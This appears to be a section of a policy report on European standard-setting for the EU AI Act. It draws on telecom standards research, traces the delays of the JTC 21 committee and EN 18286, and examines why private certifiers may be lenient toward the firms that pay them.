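Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model standard-setting as a contest in which nobody can offer concessions and each side waits for the others to give up. They find that a neutral participant who breaks deadlocks can improve the result, even without knowing which proposal is best. JTC 21 has nobody in quite that position, since Commission officials observe its meetings but do not vote.

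### Agreeing before the meeting

Large telecom companies do some of their bargaining before a proposal reaches 3GPP. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes how some 3GPP members joined dozens of outside industry associations. There they could build support for a proposal, settle the main trade-offs with other large companies and arrive at 3GPP with a polished text. A small company that disliked the design would then have had to persuade everyone to reopen it.

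Companies whose proposals succeeded in 3GPP tended to belong to more industry consortia, even after Leiponen allowed for their size, patents, industry and private alliances. But influential companies might simply join more consortia. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2008) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect by following companies over time and using natural experiments, meaning outside events that affected some companies but not others. It found that taking part in consortia increased companies' contributions to new specifications and made it easier to get changes accepted. The evidence for private alliances is more tentative, and the 2006 working paper of the same name concludes only that they "may also" help with requests for changes.

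Industry consortia also seem to affect what companies invent. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, studied 32 consortia and found that companies connected through technical ones were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents for a 3G mobile standard. This coordination is useful if any company can join, but it is a problem if membership is restricted.

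None of this shows that the resulting standards were weaker. Preparation outside the committee can save time, and careful companies could use it to promote a strict clause. Leiponen also found that most 3GPP members do not join working groups to influence the result, and suggests that they probably join to learn what the leading companies are planning. A company's presence on a committee therefore does not mean that it is lobbying.

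### Getting a patent into the standard

If a standard requires a company's patented invention, that company can charge royalties on every compliant phone or trade the patent for access to other companies' inventions. This gives it a reason to push for its own technology even when a simpler or better solution exists.

Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), in *An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims*, asked whether technical merit or participation better explained which patents were declared essential to a standard. They compared 752 US patents that companies had declared essential to W-CDMA, the most successful 3G standard, with about 9,600 others from the same technical fields and years. They measured merit by citations from later patents, and participation by the number of 3GPP work projects the patent's owner supported and the number of votes the owner held in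 ETSI, which then went up to 45.

| | Patents declared essential | Comparison patents |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, where 1 is average for the year (mean) | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 3GPP projects the owner supported (median) | 15 | 0 |
| Owner's votes in ETSI (median) | 30 | 6 |

Participation mattered more than merit in whether a patent was declared essential. With other characteristics held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in citations multiplied the odds of a patent being declared essential by 1.3 to 1.4, compared with 1.8 to 2.5 for supported projects and 1.7 to 2.6 for votes.

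There are two reasons for caution. Companies declare their own patents essential and ETSI does not check, so some of the patents may not be essential at all. Companies that support many projects may also have the best engineers. A company's number of votes is less likely to reflect the quality of its engineers, because ETSI assigned votes according to fees based on telecom revenue, but large companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

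Kang (2014), in *Patents in Standards and Innovation*, matched about 30,000 patent applications from InterDigital, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung with attendance lists from the 3GPP group responsible for the radio link. Applications by inventors who attended the meetings were about three times as likely to become essential patents as applications by colleagues who did not. Attendees may have been better inventors, since their patents also had more citations. But citations to their patents stayed roughly level before and after their first meeting, while the share of their patents that became essential rose as that meeting approached and stayed high for about three years after it.

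Companies seem to time patent applications around standards meetings. In *Just-in-Time Inventions and the Development of Standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2013) examined 77 meetings, 939 participants and more than 14,000 patents. They found that applications clustered around the meetings and that the patents in these clusters had less technical merit than others. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) call the strategy "just-in-time patenting", in which a company applies for a patent shortly before a meeting, then sends the inventor to negotiate the technology into the standard.

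Filling a standard with unnecessary patents makes it more expensive and complicated, but not necessarily less demanding. Bekkers and colleagues report that the chair of ETSI's committee on intellectual property warned in 2010 of "complicating the solutions just for getting patented technology into the standard".

AI companies have less to gain from patents in the standards discussed so far, because a requirement to keep records or appoint a responsible manager contains little that can be patented. A company can still benefit if the text matches its own procedures, but it does not collect a royalty each time a competitor complies. Companies will therefore probably fight less hard over a typical clause in EN 18286 than companies did in the mobile studies.

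### When does a company choose a strict standards body?

Companies can also influence requirements by choosing which body sets them. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's model in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* shows why some companies choose a stricter body instead of the most lenient one.

A company wants customers to adopt its technology. Customers know roughly how good it is, but part of its quality is hidden from them. The company chooses a body to examine the technology. The body learns the hidden part and decides whether to endorse the technology, and customers then decide whether to adopt it. All the bodies care about customers, but lenient ones give more weight to the company's profit. Customers know this, so they trust a lenient body's endorsement less.

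*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) models a standards body deciding whether to endorse a company's technology. The technology's value to customers is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is its known quality, *b* its hidden quality and *c* any concession the company makes, such as a lower royalty. The body endorses the technology if *a* + *b* + *c* + απ is at least zero, where π is the company's profit and α is the weight the body gives to that profit.

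In this worked example, there are no concessions, profit is 4, and hidden quality is equally likely to be anywhere from −6 to 6. The lenient body has an α of 1 and the strict body has an α of one half. A strong technology has a known quality of 1 and a weak one has a known quality of −3.

| | Lenient body endorses | Do customers then adopt? | Strict body endorses | Do customers then adopt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
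| Strong technology | 92% of the time | Yes | 75% of the time | Yes |
| Weak technology | 58% of the time | No | 42% of the time | Yes |

A company with strong technology goes to a lenient standards body, because customers will accept an endorsement from either a lenient or a strict one. A company with weak technology needs the strict body, because although the lenient one would endorse it more often, customers would expect a loss on average and not adopt the technology. If concessions are possible, the company with weak technology also has to offer more of them.

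Chiao and colleagues tested the model's predictions on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing, electronics and telecoms. They scored each body from 0 to 4 on how much it favoured the companies proposing technology, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, deciding by simple majority and having been founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions its rules required, such as free patent licences. The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so bodies that favoured companies more tended to require fewer concessions. As the model predicts, bodies in more mature technical fields, where customers presumably had fewer doubts, favoured companies more.

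The scores are rough, by the paper's own account, and the voting rules of a quarter of the bodies were unknown. The study compares the bodies' rules but does not observe how companies choose between bodies. The concessions concern patents and disputes, so a body could insist on free licences and still publish a weak safety standard.

Companies can shop around more when there are more bodies to choose from. The link between friendliness and concessions was stronger in fields with many competing bodies. Only three bodies can write harmonised standards for the AI Act, so a company that wants a presumption of conformity has almost no choice. A company that wants a voluntary certificate can choose among ISO/IEC 42001, IEEE's programme and private schemes.

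The model also depends on customers who suffer if they trust a bad endorsement. An employer that buys the Lyon company's software may care whether it finds good candidates, and will ignore a certificate that doesn't help it judge that. But a qualified applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is not the customer and has no say in whether the employer uses it. Competition between certificates could therefore improve the aspects of the software that employers notice while doing very little for applicants.

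### Security that operators could leave switched off

Mobile security standards have a similar problem, because the customers at risk rarely see which protections their network uses. Each generation has been more secure than the last, but the standards have repeatedly left out protections or made them optional for operators.

| Generation and first commercial service | Main improvements | What remained missing or optional |
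|---|---|---|
| 2G (GSM), 1991 | The phone proves its identity to the network; the radio link can be encrypted | The network does not prove its identity to the phone; encryption is weak and optional |
| 3G, 2001 | Both sides prove their identity; stronger encryption; protection against tampering with control messages | No such protection for users' data; encryption still optional |
| 4G, 2009 | Better management of encryption keys | Much the same gaps |
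| 5G, 2019 | Protection against tampering with users' data; a way to hide a subscriber's permanent identity | Operators decide whether to use either |

GSM was strict where weak security would have cost operators money. Criminals had copied the identities of older analogue phones to make calls at other people's expense, which cost US operators hundreds of millions of dollars a year in the mid-1990s. GSM therefore required the phone to prove its identity, using a secret stored on the SIM card. It did not require the network to do the same, so a fake base station could pose as a real one. Commercial interests may explain the difference, but the designers also did not consider fake base stations a realistic threat, because base stations were expensive.

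Governments had more to do with GSM's weak encryption. Jan Arild Audestad, a Norwegian engineer who took part in the work, recalled that the original proposal was for a 128-bit key. According to Audestad and other participants, British representatives wanted a much shorter one, and one participant said a British delegate had explained that this would make eavesdropping easier for the secret service. West Germany wanted strong encryption because it feared East German spying. The final key had an effective length of 54 bits, and each bit removed halves the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. These are recollections from decades later, but they agree on the main point. Most European operators were state monopolies when the work began, so it is hard to separate their interests from those of governments.

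Export controls also weakened the encryption of mobile data in the late 1990s. In 2021, Christof Beierle and colleagues showed that GEA-1, an encryption algorithm with a 64-bit key, offered only about 40 bits of security, and that this was very unlikely to be an accident. ETSI confirmed that the algorithm's designers had followed the export rules of the time.

Cost is a better explanation for the gap in 4G. Protection against tampering adds a short code to each packet, which the receiver has to check. A four-byte code makes a compressed voice packet of about 35 bytes more than a tenth larger. Operators would have had to carry the extra traffic, and manufacturers would have had to build faster chips. In 2019, David Rupprecht and colleagues demonstrated that an attacker could exploit the missing protection to redirect a user's traffic.

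The first 5G standard included the protection but required phones to support it only at 64 kilobits per second, a tiny fraction of 5G speeds. The next version required support at full speed. 3GPP also added the protection to 4G as an option, years after the first 4G networks opened. The requirements became stricter once the technology was cheaper and researchers had shown the danger, but operators may still leave the protection off.

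Backward compatibility explains why old weaknesses last. Operators keep 2G networks running for old phones, foreign visitors and equipment such as lift alarms. Many new phones will still connect to these networks, so a customer with a modern phone can end up with 1991-level security. Manufacturers were supposed to remove GEA-1 from new phones by 2013, but Beierle and colleagues found it in several later models. In 2021, Google went further than the standards required by starting to let users of some Android phones turn 2G off.

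Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but state pressure seems to have been the main reason early encryption was weak, and cost the main reason protection against tampering came late. Governments deliberately asked for some of the worst weaknesses, so companies are not to blame for all of them.

### Would AI companies behave the same way?

A phone maker cannot sell a phone until it and the network operators have agreed on a standard, so a telecom company that blocks a standard also holds up its own sales. An AI company may lose nothing by blocking one. The Lyon company, for example, can sell its ranking software without any agreement with its competitors. In Simcoe's model, delays are longer when companies lose less by waiting. But AI companies also gain less from winning, because they have fewer royalties to collect and no rival design to defeat, and this should make delays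 shorter. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the figure of 7.8 days per percentage point is not a sound basis for predicting how long JTC 21 will take. Biometrics companies are closer to telecom companies, since they need harmonised standards to avoid an outside assessment.

The need for compatibility also limits how much a telecom committee can leave optional. If two manufacturers choose different radio frequencies or message formats, their products will not connect, but a call still goes through when encryption is off. Nearly all AI safety requirements are like encryption in this respect. Hiring software works just as well for the employer if nobody has tested it for bias, so a committee can make the test optional without causing technical problems. On this point, mobile security is a better, though discouraging, guide to AI than the rest of telecom standard-setting.

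More hopefully, an AI company can run stricter tests than the standard requires on its own, whereas a phone maker could not fix GSM's missing identity check alone because the network had to take part. A weak AI standard may not constrain careless companies, but careful ones can still exceed it unless the cost puts them at a disadvantage.

If AI committees follow the GSM pattern, they are likely to make protections mandatory when they save providers money and optional when they mainly benefit others. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 partly fits this pattern, because it puts procedures for consulting people about their fundamental rights in an optional annex. But it also requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, which cost the provider money and mainly protect others. Article 17 of the AI Act explicitly requires those procedures, so the committee could not leave them out.

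## What happened when the first standards for the EU AI Act were drafted?

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) presents the committee as a way to support the work of SC 42, the international AI committee. By late 2025, JTC 21 had written its own alternative to SC 42's best-known standard. It had also missed two deadlines, and the delay had given legislators a reason to postpone much of the Act.

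### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the drafters had to start while legislators were still changing the requirements. According to the European Parliament, the first deadline was April 2025. After JTC 21 missed it, the Commission issued a new request in June 2025 that matched the final Act and set a deadline of August 2025.

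The second deadline was unrealistic because an enquiry on a European standard takes 12 weeks, and in June 2025 none of the requested drafts had reached that stage. Before August, CEN-CENELEC was already saying that the standards would be ready in 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*.

The Commission already knew how much work was left, because its February 2025 review had found problems with the drafts' detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Poorly fitted standards can leave gaps. For example, the risk management standard might refer the Lyon company to the bias standard for a limit on unequal error rates, while the bias standard is written as if the company had already set one under risk management. The company could then follow both standards without ever setting a limit. In November 2025, a JTC 21 group working on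 coherence still expected gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies between the drafts.

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the review had shown the committee's experts what the Commission expected of them. But the review came 21 months after the request and two months before the first deadline, when restructuring a draft already took a lot of work. Commission officials had been attending the committee's meetings all along, so some of these problems could perhaps have come up sooner.

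At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, the Commission confirmed that it would now assess each requested standard earlier, before the enquiry. This should prevent countries from approving a text that the Commission then refuses to cite, but it also adds a step before the enquiry can start. The cybersecurity draft was delayed partly because the Commission insisted on a text it could use. ETUC reports that the Commission reviewed the draft in late 2025 and listed the improvements the draft needed to support a presumption of conformity. The drafting team then began rewriting it.

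### Whose text to start from

The best-documented dispute was over quality management. According to an expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 and spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, large American technology companies pressed hard for the committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard in SC 42 and was also its editor in JTC 21. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, thought the standard was a poor fit for the Act because it deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products.

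The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping the international wording where it suited the Act and departing from it elsewhere. The argument delayed the start of work by more than a year. According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, and the project that became EN 18286 was approved that October. The timing suggests that the Commission's view helped settle the argument.

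JTC 21 also argued over ISO's definition of risk. The same expert said that it would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The risk management draft now excludes risks to the organisation itself. The large companies reportedly pushing for the international approach did not get what they wanted on either point.

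In its own progress chart from late 2024, JTC 21 rated more than a third of its planned standards as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Some of this similarity is deliberate, because CEN and ISO agreed in the Vienna Agreement of 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. *AI regulation, standards and reality* (Smith, 2026) describes two layers for the Act's rules on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. ISO/IEC 24970 contains the technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 adapts it to European law. Sharing a technical layer saves work and need not weaken the standards, provided that the European layer adds whatever the Act requires.

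CEN and CENELEC also held an enquiry, from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself unchanged as a European standard. Adoption would not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a customer who sees "EN" in front of the number on the Lyon company's certificate may not know that.

In ETUC's description, the planned bias standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The Lyon company is the provider, and the employer that uses its software is the deployer. If both specify that men and women should have similar error rates but neither mentions age, the standard would cover bias against an older applicant only if another part of it addressed age. The word "includes" allows for that, and the Act's own requirements still apply. Who proposed the wording is not public.

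Civil society groups have mostly published more general positions. ANEC, the consumer group, pressed for clear requirements and accountability in EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC. ANEC has also published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. There is no comparable public record of what national bodies wanted from particular clauses. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the standards system, and its code of conduct asks participants not to reveal other attendees' identities or employers.

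In an April letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman pointed out that the EU's highest court had not decided whether the public interest in access extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Her inquiry ended with a call for more openness but found no maladministration by the Commission.

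The account of company pressure therefore depends heavily on one anonymous expert, interviewed by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Hallensleben and the Commission confirmed on the record that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. Hallensleben also said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. None of these statements shows which companies argued for what in the meetings.

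### The October 2025 measures

On 30 September 2025, after both deadlines had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new JTC 21 projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, until the requested standards had completed their enquiries. Two weeks later they adopted the two measures that caused the argument: the small drafting group for six late standards, and permission to skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry.

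Some experts in the working groups objected, perhaps because someone who had spent two years on a draft could see it handed to a smaller group and be able to comment only after that group had finished. According to ETUC, the chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary. It says the boards consulted institutional partners and the four organisations with EU grants. It adds that the working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would stay open to everyone.

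An open enquiry gives commenters less influence than it appears to. If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with the comments in the next edition, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. Suppose ETUC uses the enquiry to ask that consulting affected workers become mandatory, and most countries agree but vote "yes" anyway to avoid more delay. The first edition would be published unchanged, and the Commission could cite it. A company that found a test unworkable would also have to wait for the next edition. Skipping the vote therefore favours whoever wrote the draft, whether the comments ask for stricter or more lenient requirements.

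It also does not look especially temporary. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a plan to make direct publication the default after any successful enquiry. A formal vote would take place only if the committee had agreed technical changes since the enquiry. CEN is introducing its reforms in two phases, the first in the last quarter of 2026.

### EN 18286, from draft to citation

The quality management standard was further along than the others. Its working group unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, the day the technical boards began the meeting at which they approved the shortcut.

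| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Approval of the project |
| 14 October 2025 | Unanimous agreement in the working group |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | Close of the formal vote |
| 12 July 2026 | Adoption |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation in the Official Journal |

EN 18286 went to a formal vote, although the October decision would have allowed the committee to skip it. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, reports in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) that the member countries approved the standard in a formal vote. CEN also records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June. A committee needs this vote if it makes technical changes after the enquiry, so JTC 21 probably made some.

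The scope, which is free to read in both versions, changed between the October 2025 draft and the approved version. The draft covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system, and the approved scope leaves out "improvement". It also adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service, and that it is not specific to any sector.

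Leaving out "improvement" could make the standard looser if the draft's separate clause on the subject was also removed, because companies would then not have to improve their procedures. But Article 17 of the Act does not require continual improvement, and the phrase is routine in ISO's management standards, so the committee may only have been matching the scope to the law. The sentence about high-risk systems changes little, because Article 17 applies only to providers of those systems. The stated scope of EN 18286 became slightly narrower, which is not enough to call the standard looser or stricter.

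The clause on improvement itself would be better evidence, and so would the annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights, which was optional in the draft. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, a trade union could check both without buying the standard, by asking the Commission for a copy.

Even a full comparison would miss anything that the working group had traded away before October 2025.

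### The other drafts

In October 2026, all the other requested standards were still in development, according to the European Parliament. The table compares the timetable that ETUC reported in December 2025 with what had happened by late 2026. The dates for the logging and cybersecurity drafts come from the Slovenian editions of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026).

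| Draft | Timetable in December 2025 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Finish the draft by mid-December | Enquiry draft dated May; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Enquiry from 23 January | Now three drafts; the one on logging came out in July |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | New version before Christmas | Draft came out in July |
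| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry from 11 February | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry by February | In development |
| Datasets, and bias | Working drafts by early 2026 | In development |

The risk management draft fell about five months behind schedule. In late 2025, its working group was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in the text and reviewing which organisations the standard should apply to.

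To save time, the group had earlier set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, planning to return to them in 2026 as a separate project. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a checklist of AI risks among the committee's current projects, and this appears to be the same work. The checklist is due to become a technical report, a type of document that contains no requirements. If it is the same project, the group's rush to meet a deadline led it to move the list of harms from a standard that companies follow for legal protection to a document they can ignore. This would benefit companies that disliked the list, though nobody has reported that one asked for the change.

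JTC 21 may still finish the risk management standard before the duties it supports begin. EN 18286 was cited 265 days after its enquiry ended. If the risk management standard takes as long after its enquiry ends on 11 November 2026, it will be cited in early August 2027, four months before the Lyon company has to comply. Citation would come sooner if the formal vote is skipped, or later if the Commission raises another round of objections. The standards on accuracy, datasets and bias, which matter most to a rejected applicant, are further from completion.

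### Postponing the high-risk duties

Under the original Act, the duties for hiring software and the other uses listed in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products in August 2027.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to make the start of these duties depend on whether standards and other support were available, with backstop dates in case they never arrived. At JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen that week, Commission officials told around 200 participants that the timetable was tight and briefed them on the proposal to relax it.

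The final law sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. That gave the Lyon company an extra 16 months and product makers an extra year. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Lyon company would have had to comply. The Commission had not yet cited any standards for the Act.

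Late standards were one real reason for the postponement, and the European Parliament reports that the Omnibus cites them. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities that enforce the Act, and the Commission presented its wider package as a way to cut costs for European businesses. Missing standards would have been a convenient argument for a government that wanted to reduce the regulatory burden on companies.

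The Commission could also have resisted this argument. Its spokesperson told Kroet that the standards were not mandatory and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them, though with more effort. The Commission could also have written common specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning to. It said it might issue guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. A strict fallback gives reluctant countries a reason to accept a strict standard, as the voting example showed, but guidance and a later start date give them hardly any.

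Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the standards than the original proposal did. Under that proposal, duties would have started only when the standards were ready, or at a backstop date, so a company that wanted more time would have gained from every month of argument until then. Now the duties start whether or not JTC 21 has finished, and a company that holds up a standard may have to comply without its help. A company that expects a second postponement still has a reason to delay, and the first postponement makes that expectation more reasonable.

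### Were the delays deliberate?

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies slowed JTC 21 down on purpose because they preferred to keep the work in ISO and IEC. The motive is plausible, since a multinational would rather follow one global standard than two, and anyone selling high-risk AI gained from the postponement.

The quality management dispute is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. If JTC 21 had accepted it, Europe would have had a quality management standard years earlier, but one that did not meet the law's requirements. The companies that pushed for it were backing the quickest option, and the delay arose because others refused, with good reason. Simcoe found much the same at the IETF, where commercial interests slowed standards down without anyone having to want delay for its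 own sake.

Stalling would also have been risky for companies. Until November 2025 the law had a fixed start date, so late standards could have left them with duties and no easy way to prove that they had met them. Late standards have caused problems in other industries. Smith describes how nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because the standards for certain cybersecurity duties were late. The cement industry is frustrated after waiting more than ten years for its main standard to be revised.

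Smith attributes the AI delay to the number and complexity of the standards, limited resources, the difficulty of getting a very large committee to agree, and requirements for which no established practice exists. The cement case supports part of this explanation, since it shows that European standards can run very late even when the technology is old. Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise. That explanation suits them because it draws attention away from a request that predated the final law and a second deadline that nobody could have met. But the committee's own requests for help support their explanation. In December 2025, the group drafting the dataset standard was still asking for more contributions.

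The order in which the standards arrived also counts against deliberate delay as the main cause. EN 18286 is the only one with a documented commercial fight, which delayed it by over a year, yet it was finished first. The drafts on accuracy, datasets and bias are later, although no similar fight has been reported over them. They are harder to write because they have to deal with measurement. They could also cost companies more, so quiet resistance remains possible, but there is no public evidence of it.

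However, the shortage of experts is itself linked to commercial incentives, because experts work on a standard mainly when an employer expects to benefit from it. Many companies had a reason to send people to argue about quality management, where they already had procedures and an international text to defend, but few would gain from lending a statistician for two years to work out how representative a hiring dataset has to be. Companies may have slowed the standards that matter most to job applicants by not sending anyone to write them.

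## Do certifiers go easy on the firms that pay them?

Even a strict standard does little for job applicants if the auditors who check compliance are lenient. Suppose the Lyon company hires a certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, and the auditor finds that nobody has done the required assessment of how the software could affect applicants. The auditor can withhold the certificate until the company does the assessment, or call the gap minor and recommend a pass. If the auditor is strict, the company may hire another certifier next time.

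### When leniency pays

Four quantities determine what the certifier stands to gain or lose:

- *V* is the profit it expects from the client's future business.
- *q* is the chance that the client leaves if it fails the audit.
- *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false pass.
- *L* is what exposure would cost the certifier.

A certifier that cared only about money would pass the client whenever *qV* is greater than *pL*.

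At BSI's profit margin, a certifier earns about €970 from the three-year audit priced earlier. If the client stays for five three-year periods, *V* is roughly €5,000. The other numbers are invented. If half of failed clients leave, failing a client costs the certifier €2,500 on average. If the certifier has 40 other clients of the same value and would lose them all along with its accreditation, *L* is €200,000. With a 1% chance of exposure, the expected loss from a false pass is €2,000, which is less than €2,500, so leniency is more profitable.

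| Case | Expected gain from a false pass | Expected loss | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | €2,500 | €2,000 | Yes |
| Few rivals: 10% of failed clients leave | €500 | €2,000 | No |
| Many rivals: 90% of failed clients leave | €4,500 | €2,000 | Yes |
| Outside checks raise the chance of exposure to 5% | €2,500 | €10,000 | No |
| Exposure also brings €300,000 in damages | €2,500 | €5,000 | No |
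| The client is worth ten times as much | €25,000 | €2,000 | Yes |

In the starting case, changing all fees by the same proportion doesn't affect whether the certifier gains from going easy on a client. If every fee doubled, it would have twice as much to gain from this client and twice as much to lose from the others. The number of other clients does matter, and with more than 50, the certifier would make more money by being honest. A large certifier should therefore be more careful, unless the accreditation body is afraid to close a business that thousands of firms rely on. A single very large client gives the certifier a stronger incentive to be lenient. Even with a 5% chance of exposure, the certifier in the last row would gain by passing that client.

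The effect of competition depends on who punishes lenient certifiers. If an accreditation body does, competition only pushes certifiers towards leniency, because clients that fail certification can more easily switch to a rival. If honest clients punish leniency by leaving, competition makes it easier for them to switch too, and the two effects may cancel out. Some clients may even prefer a certifier with a reputation for leniency.

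### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire and pay a private auditor since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year to measure emissions and reports to the state regulator. The regulator thought these reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, even though the scheme had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

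Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. About half, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
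- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

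The other plants kept choosing their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the readings.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
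| Dust readings just below the limit when colleges measured again | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, while the colleges found that 59% did.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants that were not paying them. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the new rules.

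Plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

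The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The evidence on pay for accuracy is weaker. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when it began, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-measurement, for example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor.

This is the best evidence that client payment and weak oversight together can corrupt an inspection market, since the trial assigned incentives at random and checked the reports against independent measurements. But the colleges could expose a false report only because the limit was a number and both teams used the same instruments. The draft risk management standard for AI lets each provider choose its own limits, so a second assessor could disagree with the first without proving that the pass was false.

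### Competition and familiarity

Most US states that test car emissions leave the work to private firms, and drivers usually choose which firm tests their car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed, which corresponds to a higher *q* in the model. The facilities were not randomly placed, so pass rates could be higher in areas with many garages because cars there are better maintained, but that makes it hard to explain the loss of failed customers. The paper also cites economic theory in which a monopoly produces less corruption than two competing firms.

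Competition does not make every kind of business less honest. A study summarised in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. A car manufacturer's customers want a safe car, whereas an emissions tester's customers include drivers with dirty exhausts who want to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes do not choose the tester.

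Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

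This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial because suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those whose buyers pay, and because no independent team measured the true number of violations. Not all the findings are about money, either. An inexperienced auditor may simply miss a blocked fire exit. A returning auditor might be protecting a client, or might have come to trust its managers. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even when they try.

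### Seals for untrustworthy websites

A lenient certifier can attract untrustworthy firms. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor to compare certified sites with others in a list of more than 500,000 popular sites. He found that 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

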